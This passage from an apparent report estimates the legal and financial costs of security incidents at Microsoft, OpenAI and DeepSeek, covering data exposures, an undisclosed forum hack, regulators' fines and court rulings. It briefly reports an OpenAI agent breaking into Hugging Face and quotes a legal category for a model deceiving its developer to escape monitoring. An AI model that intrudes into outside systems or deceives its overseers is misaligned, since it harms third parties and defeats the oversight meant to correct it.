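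No regulatory inquiry, fine or lawsuit has come to light either. Reports by CRN, The Record and Fortune mention none, but all three appeared within days of the disclosure, too early for most regulators to have acted. Regulators might have had grounds to act, because messages between colleagues can contain personal data and European data-protection law covers employees as well as customers. But a regulator would still have had to decide that the exposure posed a real risk to those people, and Microsoft's public account gave little reason to think it did.

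Microsoft's income statement for the quarter included no separate charge for the exposure, and a cost of a few million dollars would not have required one. The US rule requiring listed companies to report a material cyber incident within four business days did not take effect until December 2023. It probably would not have applied anyway, since an incident is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

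That leaves the cost of the repair. Microsoft's investigation lasted eight weeks. If ten people had worked on it full time, each costing the company 300,000 dollars a year, the bill would have been

10 × 300,000 dollars × 8/52 ≈ 460,000 dollars

The staffing estimate is a guess, but the true figure is unlikely to be many times higher. Staff time is the only cost of the exposure that Microsoft almost certainly paid.

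### Why the exposure was cheap

The most important reason is probably that the exposed files did not belong to customers. A customer whose records have been lost may have to warn its own clients, change its passwords and answer to its regulator, and it can then try to claim the cost from Microsoft. In this case, Microsoft could tell customers that they did not need to do anything. The files were also not an important product. The models at that address were already free, so Microsoft, unlike Meta, did not lose exclusive use of anything it might have sold.

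Microsoft had also closed the account to outsiders 86 days before the exposure became public. (Morris (2023), in *Microsoft AI researchers accidentally leak 38TB of company data*, wrote in Fortune that Microsoft revoked the token the day after Wiz's report, but both companies give 24 June, two days after.) Unlike with LLaMA, people who read the news on 18 September could not look at the material themselves. Microsoft could not have removed any copies already made, but nobody came forward with one.

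Wiz reported the link privately and waited for the investigation to end before publishing, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. This allowed Microsoft to fix the problem early and to publish reassurance on the same day as the bad news. Wiz gained publicity from the discovery, whereas a criminal could have sold the passwords or demanded money for the messages. Microsoft has since asked researchers for more restraint. In comments published with Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528*, a study of other over-permissive tokens, it said that using a token to view someone else's data breaks the rules of its reward programme, and that researchers can report a suspicious token without doing so. That protects the data, but it also means that outsiders will less often be able to describe what an over-permissive link exposed.

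Only the first of these reasons had much to do with how serious the mistake was. If a thief had found the same link in 2021, the mistake could have been very expensive.

### The Storm-0558 intrusion

Another Microsoft lapse that summer did far more damage. In July 2023 the company disclosed that Storm-0558, its name for a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into its email service, Exchange Online. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the credentials that prove a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and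 took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". In May 2024 Microsoft said it would tie part of its top executives' pay to progress on security, and in June its president, Brad Smith, answered questions about the board's findings before a committee of the House of Representatives.

None of this can be attributed to the AI team's link. The government announced the board's review on 11 August 2023, more than five weeks before the public learned of the exposure. The board gave seven reasons for its conclusion about Microsoft's culture, and the exposure is not among them. One of the seven was a separate intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email, disclosed in January 2024, so even Storm-0558 was not the only cause of what followed.

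In both lapses, an outsider rather than Microsoft raised the alarm. Wiz found the AI team's exposure, and the State Department detected the Storm-0558 intrusion through detailed logs it had paid extra for. But the Storm-0558 intrusion had identifiable victims, some of whom worked for a government with the power to investigate Microsoft and a large budget for buying its software. Microsoft then made matters worse by publishing a probable explanation of the key's theft on 6 September 2023 and leaving it uncorrected until March 2024, although it had told the board in November that the post was inaccurate. No victim of the AI team's exposure appeared, and nobody outside Microsoft had both a reason and the authority to demand a fuller account.

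## The breach of OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 to 2024

In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of how the company designed its AI. The public first learned of the breach more than a year later, when The New York Times reported it on 4 July 2024. Until then only OpenAI's staff and board could respond. By comparison, the LLaMA leak became public within days, and Microsoft's exposure became public three months after Wiz found it.

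### What the hacker took, and whom OpenAI told

The Times based its story on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted it as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI, and so took no model weights. The hacker also took no information about customers or partners.

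Research discussions can still be valuable to a competitor. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, partly because of competition. A rival that learned which ideas had worked could skip many failed experiments. It would still need the chips, data and engineers to build a model, whereas someone with stolen weights can run one immediately.

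Executives told employees about the breach at a company-wide meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security.

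The first reason is fairly good for customers, because, as with Microsoft's exposure, they did not need to do anything. The second is weaker, because OpenAI reached its view of the hacker without help from the FBI, which is far better equipped to find out who a hacker works for, and because a private individual can sell secrets to a government. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI was wrong about the hacker, but very few people were in a position to check.

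OpenAI confirmed the breach after the Times reported it. A spokesperson told Jackson that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024). It is still unclear how the hacker got in, how long they had access and how much of the forum they copied.

### Why silence was lawful

In 2023 the United States had no general law requiring companies to announce breaches, and hacking victims normally don't have to report the crime to the police. Every state has a breach-notification law, but these laws protect personal data. California's applies when an outsider obtains, for example, a resident's name and social security number, or an email address and its password. A discussion of how to train a language model would include such data only if an employee had posted it. In March 2023, OpenAI did disclose a ChatGPT bug that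 had exposed some subscribers' payment details.

The stock-market regulator's rule on material cyber incidents did not apply either, because it came too late for this breach, as it had for Microsoft's exposure, and OpenAI was not a listed company.

Private share sales carry some legal risk because US anti-fraud law covers them too. TechCrunch reported in April 2023, the month of the staff meeting, that venture capital firms had bought more than $300 million of OpenAI shares at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. If OpenAI had assured those buyers that nobody had breached its systems, it could have faced a claim. Saying nothing is much safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate the main anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements. What OpenAI told the buyers is not public.

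### What an AI company would have to report today

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law written for lapses at the largest AI developers. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of incident:

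- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a model's cyberattack that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

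The theft of research discussions fits none of these headings. Under the first, a company would not have to report even the theft of its best model until someone was hurt.

Customers and investors might not see a report filed under SB 53, because these reports are exempt from California's public-records law and the annual summaries that the state must produce from 2027 will be anonymized. Another provision of the law may have more effect. It requires the larger developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and forbids materially false statements about whether they do so. A company that hid a breach contradicting its published account would take a legal risk, though the forum breach did not involve weights.

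The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers send the incident reports to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These duties took effect in August 2025. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office could enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

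Under the Act, a serious incident occurs when an AI system leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A human hacker copying a forum would hardly qualify. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, which OpenAI has signed, also gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of weights "or associated assets" from secure storage. Design notes could arguably count as associated assets, but a staff chat forum is not obviously secure storage. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the forum breach in Europe, though this is less certain than in California.

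The US federal government has added no such duty. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Congress had passed no law on AI incident reporting and that the final copy of the administration's AI framework included no process for public reports, even after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. Later that month OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the accord's four points centre on internal controls and independent audits. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reported that the administration's task force met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. An auditor might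 well discover a breach like OpenAI's, but an audit does not by itself oblige a company to tell anyone else.

An unlisted American company could therefore probably still keep such a theft secret. A listed company would have to disclose it only if it judged the loss to be material.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

OpenAI's staff knew of the breach about fifteen months before the public did. According to the Times, some of them feared that China could steal the company's technology in the same way, and the incident exposed disagreements about how seriously OpenAI took security.

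Leopold Aschenbrenner was the employee whose response became public. He worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023 he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important research secrets.

Aschenbrenner gave his account of what followed in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 4 June 2024. He said he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed management about security. Within days, he said, management made its displeasure clear, and human resources gave him an official warning for going to the board. Human resources also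 told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. By his account, a company lawyer had questioned him about his views on AI progress, the government's role in AI and his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI then searched his files and found that he had shared a document on future safety and security measures with three outside researchers. It told employees that he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said that colleagues often sought outside comments this way and that he had removed the one sensitive detail before sharing the document. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything the human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him that he would have received a warning instead of being dismissed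 if he had not already been warned over the memo.

OpenAI did not answer when Transformer asked about this in June for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns the employee had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation".

Press reports differed on why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cited a report by The Information that he was dismissed for allegedly leaking to journalists, which is a more serious charge than sharing a document with researchers. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) presented the memo as the likelier cause, but supported this only with Aschenbrenner's own account. Both explanations could be partly true. The shared document may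 have prompted the dismissal while the earlier warning made the penalty heavier, and OpenAI could honestly have issued its denial if it regarded only the document as the cause. His personnel file would probably settle the matter, but neither side has published it.

It is also doubtful that the forum breach prompted the memo. OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach and told the board before Aschenbrenner joined. His own account supports this. He told Patel that he lost his job right before his "cliff", when a new employee's shares begin to vest, usually after one year. He was dismissed in April 2024, so if his cliff was at one year, he must have started after April 2023, when staff and the board already knew about the breach.

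Yet he said the major security incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo. The Times took his podcast remark to refer to the forum breach. According to a correction in the interview's transcript, an earlier link pointed to the wrong incident, but the correction doesn't identify the right one. OpenAI may have had a second incident in 2023 that it has never disclosed, or he may have learned about the first one late or misremembered the order. The Star's copy of the Times story, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), omits OpenAI's comment on the timing, so its readers could not have noticed the conflict.

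Aschenbrenner's dismissal has a known date, but it is poor evidence of a financial loss to OpenAI, because the company chose to dismiss him and the only known sum was lost by him. He turned down OpenAI's offer of equity worth close to a million dollars because he would have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI lost a researcher it had promoted a few months earlier, and he became a prominent critic of the company. Two months after his dismissal he published a widely read essay on the future of AI, in which he argued that the leading AI companies were badly protected against Chinese spies, and he later built a hedge fund on its ideas, as Fortune (2025) recounted. The essay probably did more harm to OpenAI's reputation for security than the hacker had, although that harm can't be given a dollar value.

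### Departures over other safety disputes

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, left around the same time, in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He named security among the subjects he thought the company neglected, but he did not mention the breach. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had also recruited people by promising to devote 20% of its computing power to the team's research, then abandoned the promise.

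In June, a group of current and former employees called for better protection for staff who raise concerns. Warren and Trahan (2024) summarized these disputes in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The disputes were about rushed product launches and exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares for criticizing the company.

None of these departures can be attributed to the breach. They all came before the Times story, so public criticism of the breach did not cause them. Employees had known about the breach since April 2023, and it may have added to their distrust, but those who explained why they left gave other reasons.

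### The senators' letters

OpenAI received at least three letters from members of Congress in the five weeks after the Times story. The most relevant, dated 22 July 2024, came from Brian Schatz and four other senators (U.S. Senate, 2024). Two of its footnotes cite the Times story, though its main text does not mention the breach. One footnote supports the opening reference to "recent reports" about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. The other supports the fifth of twelve questions, in which the senators asked how OpenAI would stop criminals or foreign adversaries from stealing its models, research or intellectual property. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity.

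The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) described the senators' letter as a response to press coverage of the hack, the staff departures and employees' complaints. Besides the breach, the senators asked about topics such as computing power for safety research, exit agreements and government testing of new models, and they might well have written even if the breach had not happened.

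The other two letters had different subjects. Grassley (2024) wrote on 1 August about non-disclosure agreements and did not mention the breach. A week later, Warren and Trahan asked about whistleblowers and Altman's investments.

OpenAI answered the five senators on 31 July. According to NDTV, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, assured them that the company followed rigorous safety protocols and that employees had ways to raise concerns. No fine, order or hearing over the breach is known to have followed.

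The senators had pointed out that OpenAI was working with national security agencies, the customers with the most reason to worry about foreign spies. Those agencies continued to buy from OpenAI, and in June 2025 the Department of Defense awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

### The security appointments of 2024

OpenAI strengthened its security leadership in 2024. It created a Safety and Security Committee in May. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined the board and the committee in June. In October, OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey, previously head of security at the software company Palantir, as chief information security officer.

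If the breach led to these appointments, their cost would belong in the total. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* (2024) described Nakasone's role as helping to protect ChatGPT from cyberthreats and improve AI safety. But he joined about three weeks before the Times story, so the dates don't suggest that OpenAI appointed him in response to the news. Aschenbrenner's interview appeared nine days before the appointment, but companies rarely find and vet a director that quickly.

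OpenAI has not publicly tied any of the three decisions to the forum breach. A private link is possible, since management had known about the breach for more than a year by then. But OpenAI also had other reasons to hire security experts. It was growing fast, it wanted government business, and in May it had announced that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models. Its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT.

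### Users and valuation before and after July 2024

Customers and investors could not react to the breach until July 2024, and the available user and valuation figures kept rising. OpenAI reported the user numbers itself. The February valuation comes from a sale of employees' shares and the October one from a funding round.

| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
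| February 2024 | | at least 80 billion dollars |
| August 2024 | over 200 million | |
| October 2024 | over 250 million | 157 billion dollars |

Business customers are a better test of the commercial fallout than the general public, because they give OpenAI confidential material and often check a supplier's security. OpenAI had about 600,000 paying users of its business versions of ChatGPT in April 2024 and more than a million in early September. Those figures would reflect a mass departure, but not a few dozen cautious companies deciding against signing. Morris also reported a second embarrassment in the same week, when an engineer found that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations unencrypted. Any customers who left that July may have done so because of the app.

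The valuation almost doubled between February and October. The later figure includes the 6.6 billion dollars of cash that investors had just put in, so the fairer comparison is

(157 − 6.6) ÷ 80 = 1.88

That is a rise of 88% in under eight months. The October investors could all have read about the breach, and they still bought, though perhaps at a lower price. If the news made them offer 2% less, the valuation would have been about 160 billion dollars without it, and the breach cost shareholders roughly 3 billion. Even with that loss, OpenAI would have announced one of the largest private funding rounds in history.

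Nor could an analyst find the missing 3 billion by comparing the two dates. Suppose OpenAI's value fluctuated by 3% a day, twice the figure used earlier for Microsoft. Over about 160 trading days the noise would be

3% × √160 ≈ 38%

or some 30 billion dollars on the February valuation. In that time OpenAI also released GPT-4o, a faster model available to free users, and o1, which could work through harder problems. It lost several senior people as well. Any effect of a fifteen-month-old break-in is buried under all of this.

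### How secrecy removes outside penalties

The comparison also starts too late. Customers might have worried most about OpenAI's defences in the spring of 2023, when the stolen material was fresh. But they could not cancel contracts over a breach they had never heard of, nor could investors use it to ask for a lower price. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for large companies, and promised "enterprise-grade security". Companies that signed up in its first ten months did not know that someone had broken into OpenAI's internal forum earlier in 2023, because OpenAI had not told them. Some might have decided differently had they known, though most probably would not have.

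Only insiders could have penalized OpenAI over the breach in that period. The board had the power to do so, and management had told it about the breach. But when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, only to see him reinstated days later, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it and did not cite the breach. Staff could protest or resign, but Aschenbrenner's experience, if he described it accurately, would have discouraged others.

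Simple arithmetic shows why a company might prefer silence. Let C be the cost of announcing a breach at once, p the chance that it comes out anyway, and D the cost if it does. Staying silent is cheaper on average when

p × D < C

Suppose the chance of discovery is one half, and late discovery (D) costs 50% more than prompt disclosure (C) because the company now looks dishonest as well as careless. Silence then costs 0.75C on average, a quarter less than disclosure. At those odds, disclosure would be cheaper only if D were more than twice C.

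The law can raise D that far when a breach involves personal data. Uber hid a 2016 breach affecting 57 million people and paid 148 million dollars in 2018 to settle with the US states, and a jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. OpenAI had lost research discussions, so no notification law applied and D included no comparable fine. The delay probably also made the news less damaging, since by July 2024 the forum posts described technology that was more than a year old.

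As a company becomes more valuable, its incentive to stay silent about a breach grows because it has more to lose from an announcement. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warned that voluntary disclosure by AI companies to the federal government will probably be insufficient as transparency becomes more expensive. OpenAI was worth less than 30 billion dollars when its executives decided not to announce the forum breach, and more than five times as much eighteen months later.

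## Leaks of users' personal data and the fines that followed, 2023 to 2025

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI could not have hidden this leak, because users saw it happen, but its executives were keeping the forum breach to themselves that spring. The forum breach, which occurred within a few months of the ChatGPT leak, exposed research secrets but did not bring in a regulator.

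### The ChatGPT fault of 20 March 2023

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, an open-source software library. ChatGPT's servers used redis-py to reach a cache, a fast temporary store, of user information through a shared pool of connections. Each connection had one queue for outgoing requests and another for incoming answers. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the queue. The next request on that connection collected it, even if that request came from a different user.

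The leftover answer was usually the wrong type of data and produced an error, but occasionally it was the right type, and ChatGPT showed one person's information to another. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its server that sharply increased cancelled requests and, as a result, mix-ups.

Besides chat titles, some users may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The fault may also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. These details were names, email and postal addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI thought very few people's details had reached a stranger, because the stranger would have had to open a misdirected confirmation email or the subscription page during those hours. It conceded that the same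 thing could have happened before 20 March, but had not confirmed any cases.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug, notified the affected subscribers and apologized. It did not say how many people were affected worldwide, but regulators later counted 440 in Italy and 687 in South Korea.

### Italy's temporary ban

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the fault in the press. Its president issued an urgent order on 30 March 2023, when ChatGPT had about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy. OpenAI withdrew the service there. It returned on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

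The fault prompted the inquiry, but the Garante imposed the ban mainly for other reasons. According to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority was concerned that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, produced false information about people and did not check users' ages. In April the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the ban. They covered privacy notices, ways to object or correct errors, the legal basis for training, age checks and a public information campaign, but none dealt with the security of the cache or of payment data.

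What the ban cost can be estimated only roughly. OpenAI later complained, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported, that the 15 million euro fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy. That implies revenue of about 750,000 euros. If the figure covers the four months from ChatGPT's launch to the ban, most of it probably came after OpenAI introduced the paid version on 1 February, or

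750,000 euros ÷ 2 months = 375,000 euros a month

A four-week closure would then have cost about 375,000 euros in sales. The true figure could easily be twice as high, since subscriptions were growing quickly. OpenAI also had to pay for the changes the Garante demanded.

### How much of the 15 million euros was for the leak

The Garante decided on the fine on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It divided the fine into three parts. The last column uses OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2023, which the company reported to the Garante as $1.029 billion, or about €948 million.

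| Violation | Fine | Share of the total | Share of 2023 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to report the leak to the Garante | €320,000 | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| Legal basis for training, transparency and age checks | €9,000,000 | 60.0% | 0.95% |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 | 37.9% | 0.60% |
| Total | €15,000,000 | 100% | 1.58% |

The part of the fine tied to the leak equals about three hours of OpenAI's 2023 revenue. The company had grown a great deal by the time it received the fine, and the full 15 million euros was about 0.4% of its 2024 revenue of roughly 3.7 billion dollars.

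Even the 320,000 euros was for failing to report the leak, not for the leak itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach that puts people at risk. Chiara (2025) explains in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* that OpenAI notified the Irish authority in time and assumed it would pass the news on. But a company can report to a single authority only if it has an establishment in the EU, and OpenAI did not yet have a recognized one. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) quotes the Garante's view that OpenAI should have notified the authorities of every European country whose residents were involved.

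For a company of OpenAI's size, the maximum fine for failing to report was 2% of worldwide revenue, about 19 million euros. The Garante imposed less than a fiftieth of that. It rated the violation as minor because the leak involved few people and ordinary data, and because OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly and told someone about the leak.

The Garante fined OpenAI almost eighteen times as much for the information campaign as for the unreported leak. In May 2023 the company placed an interview with its chief technology officer in one Italian newspaper and advertisements in two, although the order required it to agree the contents with the regulator first.

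The Garante's penalties do not follow the number of victims very closely. OpenAI's fine for the unreported leak came to about 727 euros per affected Italian. In November 2026 the same authority fined the telecoms company Wind Tre 1.7 million euros over breaches that exposed 365,000 customers (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines Wind Tre €1.7m over breaches that exposed 365,000 customers*), or less than 5 euros each. The fine for a small breach can therefore be high per person while the total remains trivial for the company.

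### The Court of Rome's annulment

OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within sixty days, but it appealed. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision and released the guarantee (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The court ruled only on which regulator had the power to act. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for activities that cross borders. Ireland's regulator formally recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The court held that the case should have moved to Ireland because the recognition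 came before the Garante's final decision. It reasoned that a judge would otherwise have to examine the nature of each violation before knowing which authority was entitled to examine it.

The court did not need to decide OpenAI's nine other objections, including that the fine was unfairly large. So the annulment does not mean that OpenAI had complied with the law, and lawyers disagree about what can happen next. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take over the alleged violations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique published on the European Law Blog, argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there, in which case nobody could punish that conduct.

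OpenAI's failure to report the leak to the Garante seems the least likely part of the case to be revived. The Garante treated it as a violation that had already ended, and OpenAI did notify the authority that would now have to pursue it within 72 hours. The Garante could have appealed, but in late November 2026 Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case still ended with the annulment.

OpenAI's remaining costs are its lawyers' fees, since the court left each side to pay its own, and the price of the guarantee, which ran for about ten months. At an assumed fee of 1% a year,

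15 million euros × 0.01 × 10/12 = 125,000 euros

### South Korea's fine

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also investigated the ChatGPT fault, and on 27 July 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won. Telangana Today's *South Korea* (2023) converted this to 2,829 dollars. As a share of OpenAI's revenue that year, it was

2,829 ÷ 1,029,186,389 = 0.0003%

or about a minute and a half of sales. It came to roughly 4 dollars for each of the 687 Koreans affected.

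As in Italy, OpenAI's offence was late reporting; Korean law required notice within 24 hours. Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reported that the commission imposed no penalty for poor security because its technical experts had concluded that OpenAI did not neglect the protective measures generally expected of a company. The commission also found that the privacy policy was available only in English and that OpenAI had no clear representative in the country, and it made recommendations on both points.

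The Italian decision has been annulled, so the Korean fine is the only known fine over the March 2023 fault that still stands. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened inquiries into ChatGPT in 2023. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that none had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

### The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

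The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI a long demand for documents, and the demand became public in July 2023. As in Italy, the leak was one of several subjects. The FTC asked for details of the March fault and of OpenAI's security practices, but much of the demand concerned false and damaging statements that ChatGPT made about real people.

The FTC has not publicly announced any charge, settlement or formal closure in its investigation of OpenAI. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, so that none would "unduly burden AI innovation". That makes a late penalty less likely, although the FTC can also end an inquiry without an announcement for lack of evidence. The FTC's September 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots, which also covers OpenAI, is separate.

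The FTC was unlikely to impose a large immediate fine on OpenAI because it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it negotiates an order, often lasting twenty years, and can seek heavy penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An order against OpenAI would have cost the company little at first but made every later lapse with personal data much riskier.

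### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a chatbot that performed nearly as well as the best American ones and appeared to have cost much less to build. Wiz, the security firm that had found 38 terabytes of exposed Microsoft data, examined DeepSeek's public-facing systems and quickly found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in readable form and secret keys. A visitor could also have taken control of the database. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January. It is not known whether anyone else had accessed the database before Wiz did.

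This exposure was probably worse than the ChatGPT fault in both volume and sensitivity, since people tell chatbots things they would not put in a subscription form. Government bans followed within days, but the governments cited reasons other than the exposure.

| Main stated reason | Government and date (2025) | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state access or influence | Texas, 31 January | Ban on state devices |
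| | Taiwan, 31 January | Ban in government agencies |
| | Australia, 4 February | Ban on federal government devices |
| | New York State, 10 February | Ban on state devices |
| | Czech Republic, 9 July | Ban in public administration |
| Poor answers about data collection and storage | Italy, 30 January | Order to stop processing Italians' data |
| Unclear transfers of data to other companies | South Korea, 15 February | Halt to new downloads, lifted in April |
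| Unlawful transfers to China | Berlin's data protection authority, 27 June | Request that Apple and Google remove the app |

None of these governments gave the open database as its main reason for acting. Taiwan came closest, citing information leakage as well as cross-border data transfers. The Italian order came the day after Wiz's report, but the Garante had sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January, the day before the report. Many Western governments had also barred the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from official devices in 2022 and 2023 without any such exposure. They would very likely have barred DeepSeek too, even if its database had been secured.

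The exposure may still have made the bans easier to defend, and some officials surely had it in mind. Its separate effect can't be measured because DeepSeek is private, most of its users paid nothing, and no regulator is known to have fined it over the database. Italy's ban was still in force in 2026, when Cross-Border Data Forum attributed it to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, about a dozen European authorities were investigating the company separately because it had no EU establishment, so no single authority had the lead.

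### The breach at Mixpanel

OpenAI's next leak of personal data began at its analytics supplier, Mixpanel, which recorded how people used the website where software developers manage their OpenAI accounts. An attacker tricked Mixpanel staff with fraudulent text messages and, in November 2025, copied some of its customers' data. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected records on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

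The records contained developers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers, but no chats, passwords, payment details or API keys. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training courses, described the material as limited analytics metadata. The main danger was that a criminal could use it to impersonate OpenAI in a convincing message to someone who managed a company's account. The attacker never entered OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI had chosen to send Mixpanel the names and email addresses, which an analytics tool does not need to count clicks.

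OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its services and stopped using the supplier. The date of the decision and OpenAI's stated reason for it are known, but Mixpanel bore the cost, and the value of the contract it lost is not public.

Users also filed proposed class actions, lawsuits on behalf of everyone affected, against Mixpanel and OpenAI. No judgment or settlement is known. US federal courts require a concrete injury, and the exposure of a name and email address may not be enough. California law lets residents claim roughly 100 to 800 dollars each after certain breaches without proving a loss, but only for the sensitive kinds of data that its breach-notification law also protects, such as an email address with its password. The Mixpanel records do not appear to include such data.

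### Personal data compared with company secrets

OpenAI faced greater legal exposure for leaking users' payment details in 2023 than for letting a hacker copy its research discussions that year. Users had legal rights over their payment details. In Europe, they could claim compensation for harm, and a public authority could investigate without waiting for a complaint, fine the company and stop the service. The copying of the research discussions harmed OpenAI itself. It could have sued the hacker under trade-secret law, but nobody could use that law to sue OpenAI for guarding its own secrets badly, and the company had no duty to report the theft.

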